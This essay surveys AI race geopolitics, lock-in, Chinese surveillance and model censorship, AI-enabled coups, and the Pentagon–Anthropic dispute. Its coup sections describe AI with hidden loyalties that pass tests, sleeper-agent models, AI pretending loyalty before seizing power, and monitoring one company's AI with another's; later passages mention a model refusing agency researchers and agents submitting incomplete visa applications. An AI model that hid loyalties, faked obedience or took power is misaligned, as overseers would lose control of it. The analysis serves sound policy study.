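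Distillation requires no break-in. The follower queries the leader's model and trains its own on the answers. It needs access to the model to do this, and it learns what the leader's system can do but may not learn how to build the next one. Published papers and open weights supply some of the missing knowledge, and rivals can learn from an announcement alone which approach is worth funding. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double without such help, which suggests that these leaks now matter a great deal.

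Leaks could matter less once a project is close to superintelligence. A company that keeps its best model for its own research gives outsiders nothing to distil, and it can also stop publishing. Espionage would still be possible, and secrecy would make it more valuable. Today's leaks are therefore good evidence that ordinary commercial leads do not last, but weaker evidence that a secret project would lose its lead.

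### Being first and making use of it

A country can also develop a technology first and gain little from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise less by inventing a general-purpose technology first than by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes many people with the right skills. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools in one industry after another.

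Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on electricity to argue that rivals can keep up with gradual military gains. They add that a state's advantage might come from using AGI throughout its economy, regardless of who built it first.

Fearon says that any new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people who disagree, which adds to the usual delays of procurement and production. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on AI.

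Diffusion theory is based on technologies that people had to learn to use. If AI systems could run the factories and train the soldiers themselves, the shortage of skilled people that slowed earlier technologies would matter less. Building and powering machines would still take time, so the lag would shrink but not disappear. The theory is therefore more convincing for AI roughly as it is now than for the superintelligence that people fear could lead to lasting control.

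### Why control might last

Past tyrannies have not lasted. Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether this was luck or something inherent in such regimes. He was writing about a chapter that he later published as *The totalitarian threat* (2008).

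Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as he did. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling dangerously behind, but what they learn tends to weaken their belief. He concluded that the technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem, and the political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the outside examples.

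AI might solve the succession problem. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error, and to build institutions that pursue those goals competently for millions of years or more. Digital files can be copied exactly and checked against one another, so an AI's weights could be stored and reloaded, as Forethought describes. The reloaded AI would judge each new case as the original did, whereas human successors reinterpret their founder's wishes. Riedel, a physicist, had earlier sketched the argument in informal notes. The blog Cold Takes relied on them for its account of societies stable for billions of years, which the blog's author conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* was "pretty hand-wavy".

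That only works if the founders know how to give an AI the goals they intend. If they get the goals wrong, they preserve the error, and the result is closer to a loss of control than to a tyranny of their choosing. They would also have to give up their own power to change the system, because someone else could later seize that power. They could then no longer correct a mistake, and few rulers have been willing to accept such a limit on themselves.

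Rivals inside the regime are the next obstacle. AI police and soldiers would not defect, which removes one way dictators fall. But people would still have to hold the credentials that command them and run the data centres. Before the system is complete, each of these people has a motive to take it over, and the struggle might produce a different ruler or leave the system unfinished. Once it is complete, an AI that watched every official could make plotting very difficult. The regime is therefore most vulnerable during the transition, and its opponents would have to act then.

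Pressure from abroad is harder to remove. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a regime seeking permanence would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which it considers very difficult. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that the institution they describe could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A government that controlled only its own territory would not meet that condition, and if Fearon is right about deterrence, it could not meet it by conquering its nuclear rivals.

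AI could still weaken the outside pressure that Caplan relied on. He assumed that a closed regime can keep up only if its people learn from freer countries, so it falls behind. If AI systems did the research, the regime could stay competitive while its officials learned nothing from abroad. The governments of several nuclear powers might then make themselves impossible to remove from within, each safe from the others, and most of humanity could end up under lasting tyranny even if no country won the AI race.

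## How dangerous would control by the Chinese state be?

Those who want the United States to stay ahead usually base their case on what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence.

### The case that democracies must be first

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that a dictator could use it against his own people as well as foreigners. AI systems could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. Robot police and soldiers would obey a single leader, who would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings.

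In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", build powerful AI quickly and slow its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that joined. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the coalition's terms to competing with it.

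Amodei took a darker view in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocrats today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because most people would refuse sufficiently extreme ones, and that AI would remove this limit. A country with powerful AI could also overwhelm countries without it, in something like "a war between humans and mice". He fears that the two effects together could produce a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might create one, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies, because no other government combines such strength in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state.

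The case that control by the Chinese state would be dangerous has four premises. The first is that the Party faces no legal check that could stop it from abusing AI. The second is that it already uses AI to watch and control people on a large scale. The third is that it would extend its control abroad if it could. The fourth, that the result would last, depends on the arguments about lock-in in the previous section.

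Few people dispute the first premise. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and even the very rich have little protection from the state. For example, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was detained for months after he angered the Party, according to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The same four economists also produced some of the best evidence on the second premise.

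### What facial recognition did to protest

"AI-tocracy" examines whether Chinese police buy AI to control unrest, and whether it works. It uses news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. Among almost three million government contracts, it finds about 28,000 purchases of facial recognition by local police and other security agencies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang, specified a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

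Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the economists also looked at unrest they could trace to the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether crowds gather but give police no other obvious reason to buy software. The estimated effect of weather-related unrest was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

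They used the weather again to test whether the technology reduced protest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards weather that favours protest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same shift raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. When the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals made no clear difference, which suggests the results are not simply due to some local governments being richer or more modern.

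The study partly supports the second premise. The estimate of one quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the weather's effect also remained. The economists say they do not take their findings to mean that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020 and cover facial recognition, a much weaker tool than the systems Amodei fears.

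In the same study, police forces hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small version of the longer-term danger that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe, in which a government needs fewer people who could refuse an order.

The other result is that companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, repression gave Chinese companies money and data that helped them advance. This is contrary to what economists have often expected of autocracy, and to Caplan's argument in the previous section, which relied on closed regimes falling behind.

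### Selling surveillance abroad

China also sells this technology to other governments, and some writers treat these sales as evidence for the third premise. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215.

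The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data had 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy had 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of political unrest, and these purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. American companies might be less willing to announce sales to dictators, which would distort the comparison, but leaving the United States out of the data changed the results little.

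Chinese technology therefore seems to help foreign rulers stay in power. But demand from those rulers explains the sales at least as well as a plan made in Beijing does. Governments buy more when they face unrest, and the Chinese companies that sell the systems have a commercial motive. A president who uses Chinese cameras to watch the opposition still makes his own decisions, and may be no more obedient to China than before.

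These exports matter more for the danger that several regimes will exist side by side, each impossible to remove. Amodei compares this outcome to the rival autocratic blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If AI surveillance becomes good enough to prevent any revolt, selling it could spread lasting tyranny to other countries without conquest.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Language models give the state another means of control. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and companies have to turn those broad phrases into limits on what a model will do.

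In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and the answers they did give were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology do not explain all of it.

To test whether models that refuse requests are simply cautious about everything, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same requests set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Scholars of Chinese censorship have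 found the same pattern on social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 accurate claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Ten models treated these claims much like other political material. It attributes part of two Chinese laboratories' low scores to censorship rather than concern for safety.

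Censorship in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, but people who run their own copy avoid any filter that the company applies only to its own service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 using questions in Mandarin about 646 sensitive topics, reports that the company's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which is a filter of this kind. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of restriction, but they also found the difference between requests about China and requests about other places in models with open weights.

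Chinese censorship can also affect models built outside China. Fortune (2026) reported research suggesting that Chinese state media influence American models through training data, though the research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the models.

These tests show that a government can get private companies to build its political priorities into AI. It might one day get them to make systems loyal to a ruler, which would be much more serious than a chatbot that avoids Tiananmen. For now the method is crude. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick, and that refusals extended to some criticism that had little to do with organising people.

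### Authoritarian and aggressive

Most of this evidence concerns how the Party treats people in China. Critics of the case for democratic leadership object that a government can be authoritarian without being aggressive. Franco's Spain was a harsh dictatorship for more than thirty years but conquered none of its neighbours, while the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003. One would need to look at China's conduct abroad to judge whether it would use AI to dominate the world.

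This objection applies to Amodei's ranking. He says he worries most about those with the most access to AI, those who already have the most political power, or those with a history of repression. None of these criteria measures a wish to rule other countries. He also says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's use of AI, which is a stronger reason to fear for them than to expect world conquest.

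China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But it claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force, and it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. This record is evidence that the Chinese government is willing to coerce its neighbours over territory it regards as its own, but weak evidence that it plans to govern distant countries such as Brazil or France.

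Those who want democracies to be first have two good replies. First, intentions can change with opportunities. If a state has never been able to dominate the world, its past restraint may reflect a lack of power. Second, the Party's desire for security at home could lead it to seek control abroad. Free countries shelter dissidents and show Chinese citizens that there are other ways to live. If the Party wanted to rule forever and had the means to remove that threat, it might use them even if it had no desire for an empire.

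The first reply applies to any holder of a decisive advantage, including the United States. The second applies more specifically to autocracies, but AI could weaken it. A regime that could watch every citizen and shape their beliefs would have less to fear from foreign examples, and might feel secure enough to leave the rest of the world alone.

The third premise is therefore much less certain than the first two. If China had a decisive advantage, relying on its goodwill would be reckless, but the same evidence does not justify treating world domination as its settled aim.

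### Would the Party trust a superintelligence?

Another objection is that a party so concerned with control would be slow to build something it could not control. The refusals that Liu and colleagues recorded fit this view. Chinese models would not reliably help even the government's supporters to organise, which suggests that their developers expect the authorities to distrust any organisation they do not direct. A superintelligence with its own aims would threaten the Party far more than supporters organising independently.

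But a state can carefully control a model's answers without controlling its actions. The restrictions on Chinese models mostly concern politics, and a system could refuse to discuss Tiananmen and still have serious hidden faults of another kind. Officials in an autocracy also have reasons to conceal bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as Covid-19. An engineer who found that a prized AI system was deceiving its makers might hesitate to report it.

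If the Party's caution did lead it to build only systems that obeyed it, that would make a loss of control less likely but a tyranny that worked as its rulers intended more likely. Caution would reduce both dangers only if it led China to stop short of superintelligence, and it is unclear from the public record whether it would.

### Regimes change, and bad ones can end

The Chinese state of 2050 may be as different from today's as Deng's China was from Mao's. Taiwan and South Korea were both dictatorships until the late 1980s. A forecast that assumes China's government will stay as it is under Xi Jinping could therefore overstate the danger.

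AI might make such changes rarer. Mass protest helped to end military rule in South Korea, and *AI-tocracy* suggests that even facial recognition can reduce protest. Much would depend on who was in power when stronger AI arrived, because that leader would have the best chance of shaping what followed.

Even if China gained great power over other countries, its control would still have to become both worldwide and permanent to be an existential catastrophe, and the obstacles to each are large. Amodei argues that nuclear weapons may not prevent a takeover, because propaganda and surveillance could subdue a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. That is possible, but such a gradual takeover would also give its targets time to notice and build defences.

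Amodei then argues that effective defences would require AI comparable to the attacker's. This is a good argument against letting China get far ahead, but a weaker one for putting China far behind, because roughly equal AI would also be enough for defence.

### American dominance as seen from China

Chinese scholars have long discussed the same worry about American power. Wang Jisi, a specialist on the United States at Peking University, wrote in a 2012 monograph with the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal that people in China strongly believed that America's ultimate goal was to preserve its dominance and that it would therefore try to stop China from rising. In February 2023 China's foreign ministry made the accusation officially, in a paper on "US hegemony" that listed wars, coups, sanctions and restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The paper is propaganda and leaves out China's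 own conduct, but the fear Wang described predates the dispute over AI.

Some American statements on AI give Chinese readers grounds for that fear. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the stakes include "whether the CCP survives". Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers the idea that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Party official who read these passages could reasonably conclude that an American lead would threaten the government's survival.

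The two fears are not equally well founded. American presidents face elections, courts and a free press, though a later section considers how well these checks would work if AI concentrated power in a few hands. But American voters and courts mainly protect Americans. Iraqis had no vote on the 2003 invasion, and Chinese citizens would have none on how Washington used a superintelligence. Whether American control would be safer for people outside the United States depends on how Americans would treat them, as well as on how Americans govern themselves.

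### How much worse would it have to be?

Even if control by China would be worse than control by the United States, that alone would not justify racing, because racing has dangers of its own. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's political preferences, mainly because nobody knows how to control the AI that the winner would build.

A simple calculation can put these considerations together. Let *d* be the amount by which racing reduces the chance of lasting Chinese dominance, and assume that American dominance becomes more likely by the same amount. Let *C* and *A* be the shares of humanity's future value that we should expect to lose under Chinese and American dominance, with extinction counted as a loss of 1. Let *x* be the extra chance of extinction that racing brings through war or loss of control. Racing is then worthwhile only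 if

*d* × (*C* − *A*) > *x*.

If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of extinction, the required difference is as follows:

| Reduction in the chance of Chinese dominance | How much worse than American dominance it must be, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2.00 |
| 3 percentage points | 0.67 |
| 6 percentage points | 0.33 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.20 |

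In the first row, Chinese dominance would have to be much worse than extinction. Some people think a world of endless suffering would be worse than an empty one, but they would have to expect Chinese dominance to bring endless suffering, not just a lack of freedom.

*C* depends heavily on how likely Chinese dominance is to become a permanent tyranny. Suppose it had a 30% chance of becoming a permanent worldwide tyranny, that such a tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value, and that a temporary one would destroy almost none. *C* would then be 0.24. If American dominance had a 5% chance of ending the same way, *A* would be 0.04. The difference is 0.20, so to be worthwhile, racing would have to reduce the chance of Chinese dominance by more than ten percentage points. If Chinese dominance instead had a 60% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, a reduction of about four and a half points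 would be enough.

All these figures are invented, but the formula helps locate the weakest part of the argument. Writers who want democracies to be first write mostly about *C*, the horror of an AI-enabled dictatorship, and less about *d*. There are few signs that the Chinese state is leading a sprint to superintelligence, and Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones that an American sprint could either leave China behind or speed it up. The Party's record makes it reasonable to prefer American to Chinese dominance, but that preference supports racing only if racing would make American dominance much more likely.

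## Would control by Washington or an American company be safer?

Much of the case for preferring American to Chinese dominance rests on elections, courts and a free press, none of which can restrain a government on its own. A judge's order to a president, for example, only works if officials and soldiers refuse to act against the law. If AI could do their jobs, an American government would be much harder to restrain, and a company that supplied the AI might be too.

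### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can weaken a government by refusing to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the Forethought researcher gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. The soldiers were part of that society, and the country could not run well without everyone else's cooperation.

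Soldiers usually matter most to whether a coup succeeds. Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded worldwide, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they support whichever side they expect to win. In a country where officers expect one another to obey the constitution, hardly anyone will join a plot.

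Elected leaders can also take power gradually, in what is called an executive coup, by filling the courts with loyalists and weakening the legislature until nothing can stop them. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks mature democracies are less secure against executive coups than against military ones. Even so, the leader needs many helpers and has to offer them an ideology, or at least an excuse.

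AI could remove the need for human helpers. A robot soldier would have whatever loyalties its makers gave it. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and Davidson notes that Trump met friction when he wanted the military's help against protests. Davidson says it might be entirely legal under current law to program military robots simply to obey the president. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, a familiar problem in oil-rich countries.

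Today's AI cannot replace an army, but it is starting to let fewer people do some government work. The contractor Booz Allen reports that one analyst, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed the security of eight working systems in 12 days. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the company said a review of this size used to take a larger team several months.

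### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the fullest account of the danger, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely.

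One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, which could come about without any plot. Suppose that during a crisis an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which to obey first if they conflict. The head of state, as formal commander of the armed forces, has a reasonable argument for taking priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

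AI could also have hidden loyalties, doing its official job and passing its tests while secretly serving someone else. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. Building a hidden loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing would currently be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work. If AI systems did that work, the head of a company could order it without involving another human. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army that bought a later system would have to detect a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

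The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If research moved ten times faster, as described earlier, a six-month delay would put a company's insiders about five years of ordinary progress ahead of everyone else, including Congress and the courts.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run enough copies of its AI to match the labour of 5 to 50 billion people, provided AI could match human work using no more computation than a brain does. That assumption is generous, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be equivalent to 5 million workers, more than the federal government's entire civilian staff. A chief executive or a president could demand unrestricted use of these AI workers, whether for productivity or for national security.

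These factors also make one another worse. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to insert hidden loyalties that nobody else could find.

### How each could lead to a seizure of power

In the military, the danger comes from a command structure that gives one person too much authority over automated forces, or from a supplier whose systems are secretly loyal to someone else. An outsider with far better hacking abilities than anyone else might also take control of the forces. Davidson suggests that a usurper could win with the secret loyalty of only a tenth of the forces if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing military systems to do nothing in such a crisis is therefore not necessarily safe.

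An elected leader might not need robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use, because investigating everyone would take too many people. With cheap AI labour, a president could enforce the law selectively against opponents, watch far more citizens, and replace officials who object or leak, including election officials. Much of this could be legal at each step, so AI that refused only illegal orders would still help with it.

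A company has no army and no legal authority over one. But it could gain power through hidden loyalties in the AI systems it sells, or by becoming so dominant in industry that the government could no longer restrain it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then its factories. By the time the government tries to break it up, the company can already build its own military force.

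A coup by a company is the easiest scenario to doubt. Factories and data centres are large, conspicuous and dependent on the electricity grid, and an alarmed government could cut off the power or arrest the chief executive. The coup would also need many things to go right. If it needed five, each with an even chance, the overall chance would be about 3%. But that calculation assumes the five are independent, and a large enough lead in AI would make all of them easier.

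Another objection is that a usurper would have to trust the AI, and one who could not reliably instil loyalty might end up with systems that only pretended to be loyal. Forethought accepts this, but suggests that such a coup could succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. Poor control over AI would therefore make a human tyranny less likely to last, but the attempt would still be dangerous.

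A coup in one country is also not an existential catastrophe by itself. Forethought argues that if it happened in the country leading in AI, the new rulers might come to control the rest of the world. They would face the obstacles described earlier, especially other countries' nuclear weapons, so lasting tyranny over Americans would be easier to achieve than over everyone.

Of the three routes, the one through elected office has the most evidence. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies in recent decades without AI. The AI tools that would help such leaders most, those for surveillance and paperwork, are also less technically demanding than robot armies.

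### Does the race with China make this worse?

Presidents and chief executives would have reasons to want obedient AI even if China did not exist. But the race could weaken the resistance they meet, starting in the armed forces, where generals have good reason to be wary of weapons that might turn on their own government. Testing whether a robot would refuse unlawful orders in a wide range of strange situations takes time, and the danger can seem theoretical when a rival is already automating its forces. Forethought expects competition between militaries to drive automation for this reason, and says that a war, or even the threat of one, could lead armies to deploy such weapons in a hurry. In other crises, such as pandemics, natural disasters and political instability, it says a head of state could use emergency powers to bring in AI quickly with little supervision from the legislature.

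Fear of theft encourages secrecy. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He cited the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but did not say a state was involved. Better security is a reasonable response, and Forethought recommends it as a defence against hidden loyalties. But security becomes dangerous if it keeps out auditors and legislators while leaving senior executives unchecked.

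Competition with China is also the main reason people propose merging American AI projects into one, as in the 2024 call for a new Manhattan Project.

As long as China has comparable AI, someone who seized power in Washington would find it very hard to extend that power to the whole world. A wide American lead would reduce the pressure to rush but remove this outside check, so it would be safer only if the checks inside the United States were strong.

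### One national project or several

A single project would be easier to guard than several, and it would end the race between American companies. It could also spend more on safety without losing customers to a less careful competitor.

Forethought, however, argues that if there were only one project, nobody could check it. Nobody outside it would understand the latest methods for hiding or detecting loyalties in AI systems, and the project's own systems could be compromised if they took part in an audit. If there were several projects of similar ability, a government could use one company's AI to monitor another's. With no competitors, a single project would also have less reason to share its best systems, and any flaw in its AI would affect the entire government.

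To see where the two sides differ, suppose each project independently has a 5% chance that its AI acquires a hidden loyalty to someone inside the project.

| | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that most of them are compromised | 5% | 0.7% |

If one compromised project could seize power alone, having three projects would be almost three times as dangerous as having one. If the honest projects could detect or stop the compromised one, having three would cut the risk to about a seventh. Which case applies depends mostly on how close together the projects are, because a project years behind cannot restrain the leader. The projects might also be compromised together, for instance if the same official pressured all of them.

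The first row applies to theft by a foreign government, since a spy needs to steal from only the weakest project. Having several projects therefore protects better against a coup than merging them would, but worse against espionage, and a person's view of the merger will depend partly on which they fear more.

Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government centralises it anyway, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, with several organisations allowed to sell access to what the project builds. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries would oversee the work, and no single official would have too much power. This advice seems right as long as several American companies have similar capabilities. If one pulled far ahead, keeping the others in business would do less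 good, and the leader would need much the same restraints as a national project.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and one of these companies, Anthropic, fought over who decides how the military may use AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February the company rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop its limits on those uses. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

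The Pentagon's first argument is about reliability. Its lawyers told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. They argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that the terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits most accounts describe. He asked who was in the military's supply chain if not weapons developers, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

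The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Voters elect the president but not Anthropic's directors, so a company that could decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out would hold private power over the state. But "lawful" may be too weak a limit, because the law was written for armies and police forces made up of people who could refuse orders. If AI takes over their work, a supplier's refusal could partly replace theirs.

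The courts reached opposite results under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but did not let it forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

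On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, but this one covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, and it excused the Pentagon's failure to follow procedures that the law requires beforehand. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the judges read ambiguous parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

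In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic said the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that this and future administrations could punish any company that fell out of favour, and that the ruling could deprive the government of advanced AI while it was competing with China. Competition with China can therefore also be an argument for tolerating a company's limits. In November the government asked the full court to refuse the rehearing, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably agree to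 rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

If the ruling stands, the executive will have strong leverage over any supplier that sets limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Courts still offer some protection, and one blocked the wider punishment, but they protect companies less when the government invokes national security.

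Companies still have some power, though. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Since the Pentagon accepted those contracts, the dispute may have been as much about how the limits were worded, and who interprets them, as about what they covered.

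### How much power does a company have?

Private companies also decide who may use some of the most sensitive AI. From December, American public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds weaknesses in software, only if Anthropic approved them under its own verification programme. Some organisations in an earlier trial had, by their own count, found at least 129,000 confirmed weaknesses in four months, according to unwire.hk, though Anthropic did not say how serious these were. By controlling access to such a model, a company also decides who can defend against these weaknesses first.

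Restricting access is sensible because the same model could help attackers. But a public agency then depends on the judgement of a private company, which can change its criteria without a vote or a hearing. This gives the company influence, but far from control of a country, since the agency can use other suppliers and a court can order the company to obey the law.

A chief executive faces fewer checks inside the company than a president does inside the government. Employees have no bill of rights, and the chief executive has no fixed term and often no effective opposition. But a company faces more outside checks than a government does, including police, regulators and competitors. An American company would therefore be a safer holder of powerful AI than the government only while the government could still restrain it. If the two merged, or one came to depend completely on the other, the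 combination could have the government's coercive power and the company's weak internal checks.

### The Accord, the Force and the states

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies to supervise themselves. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

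The Accord could lead to embarrassing findings about careless companies. But it sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies can choose their own examiners. The Accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission as dangers, but it does not mention models that secretly serve a company's own leaders, or a government that misuses what it buys. It gives officials no new legal power and creates no new duty for judges to enforce, though it says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

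Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and named Clayton to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a study of three subjects, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton wants the government to be the "cop on the beat", and the Force is considering making companies report serious incidents. He cited one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

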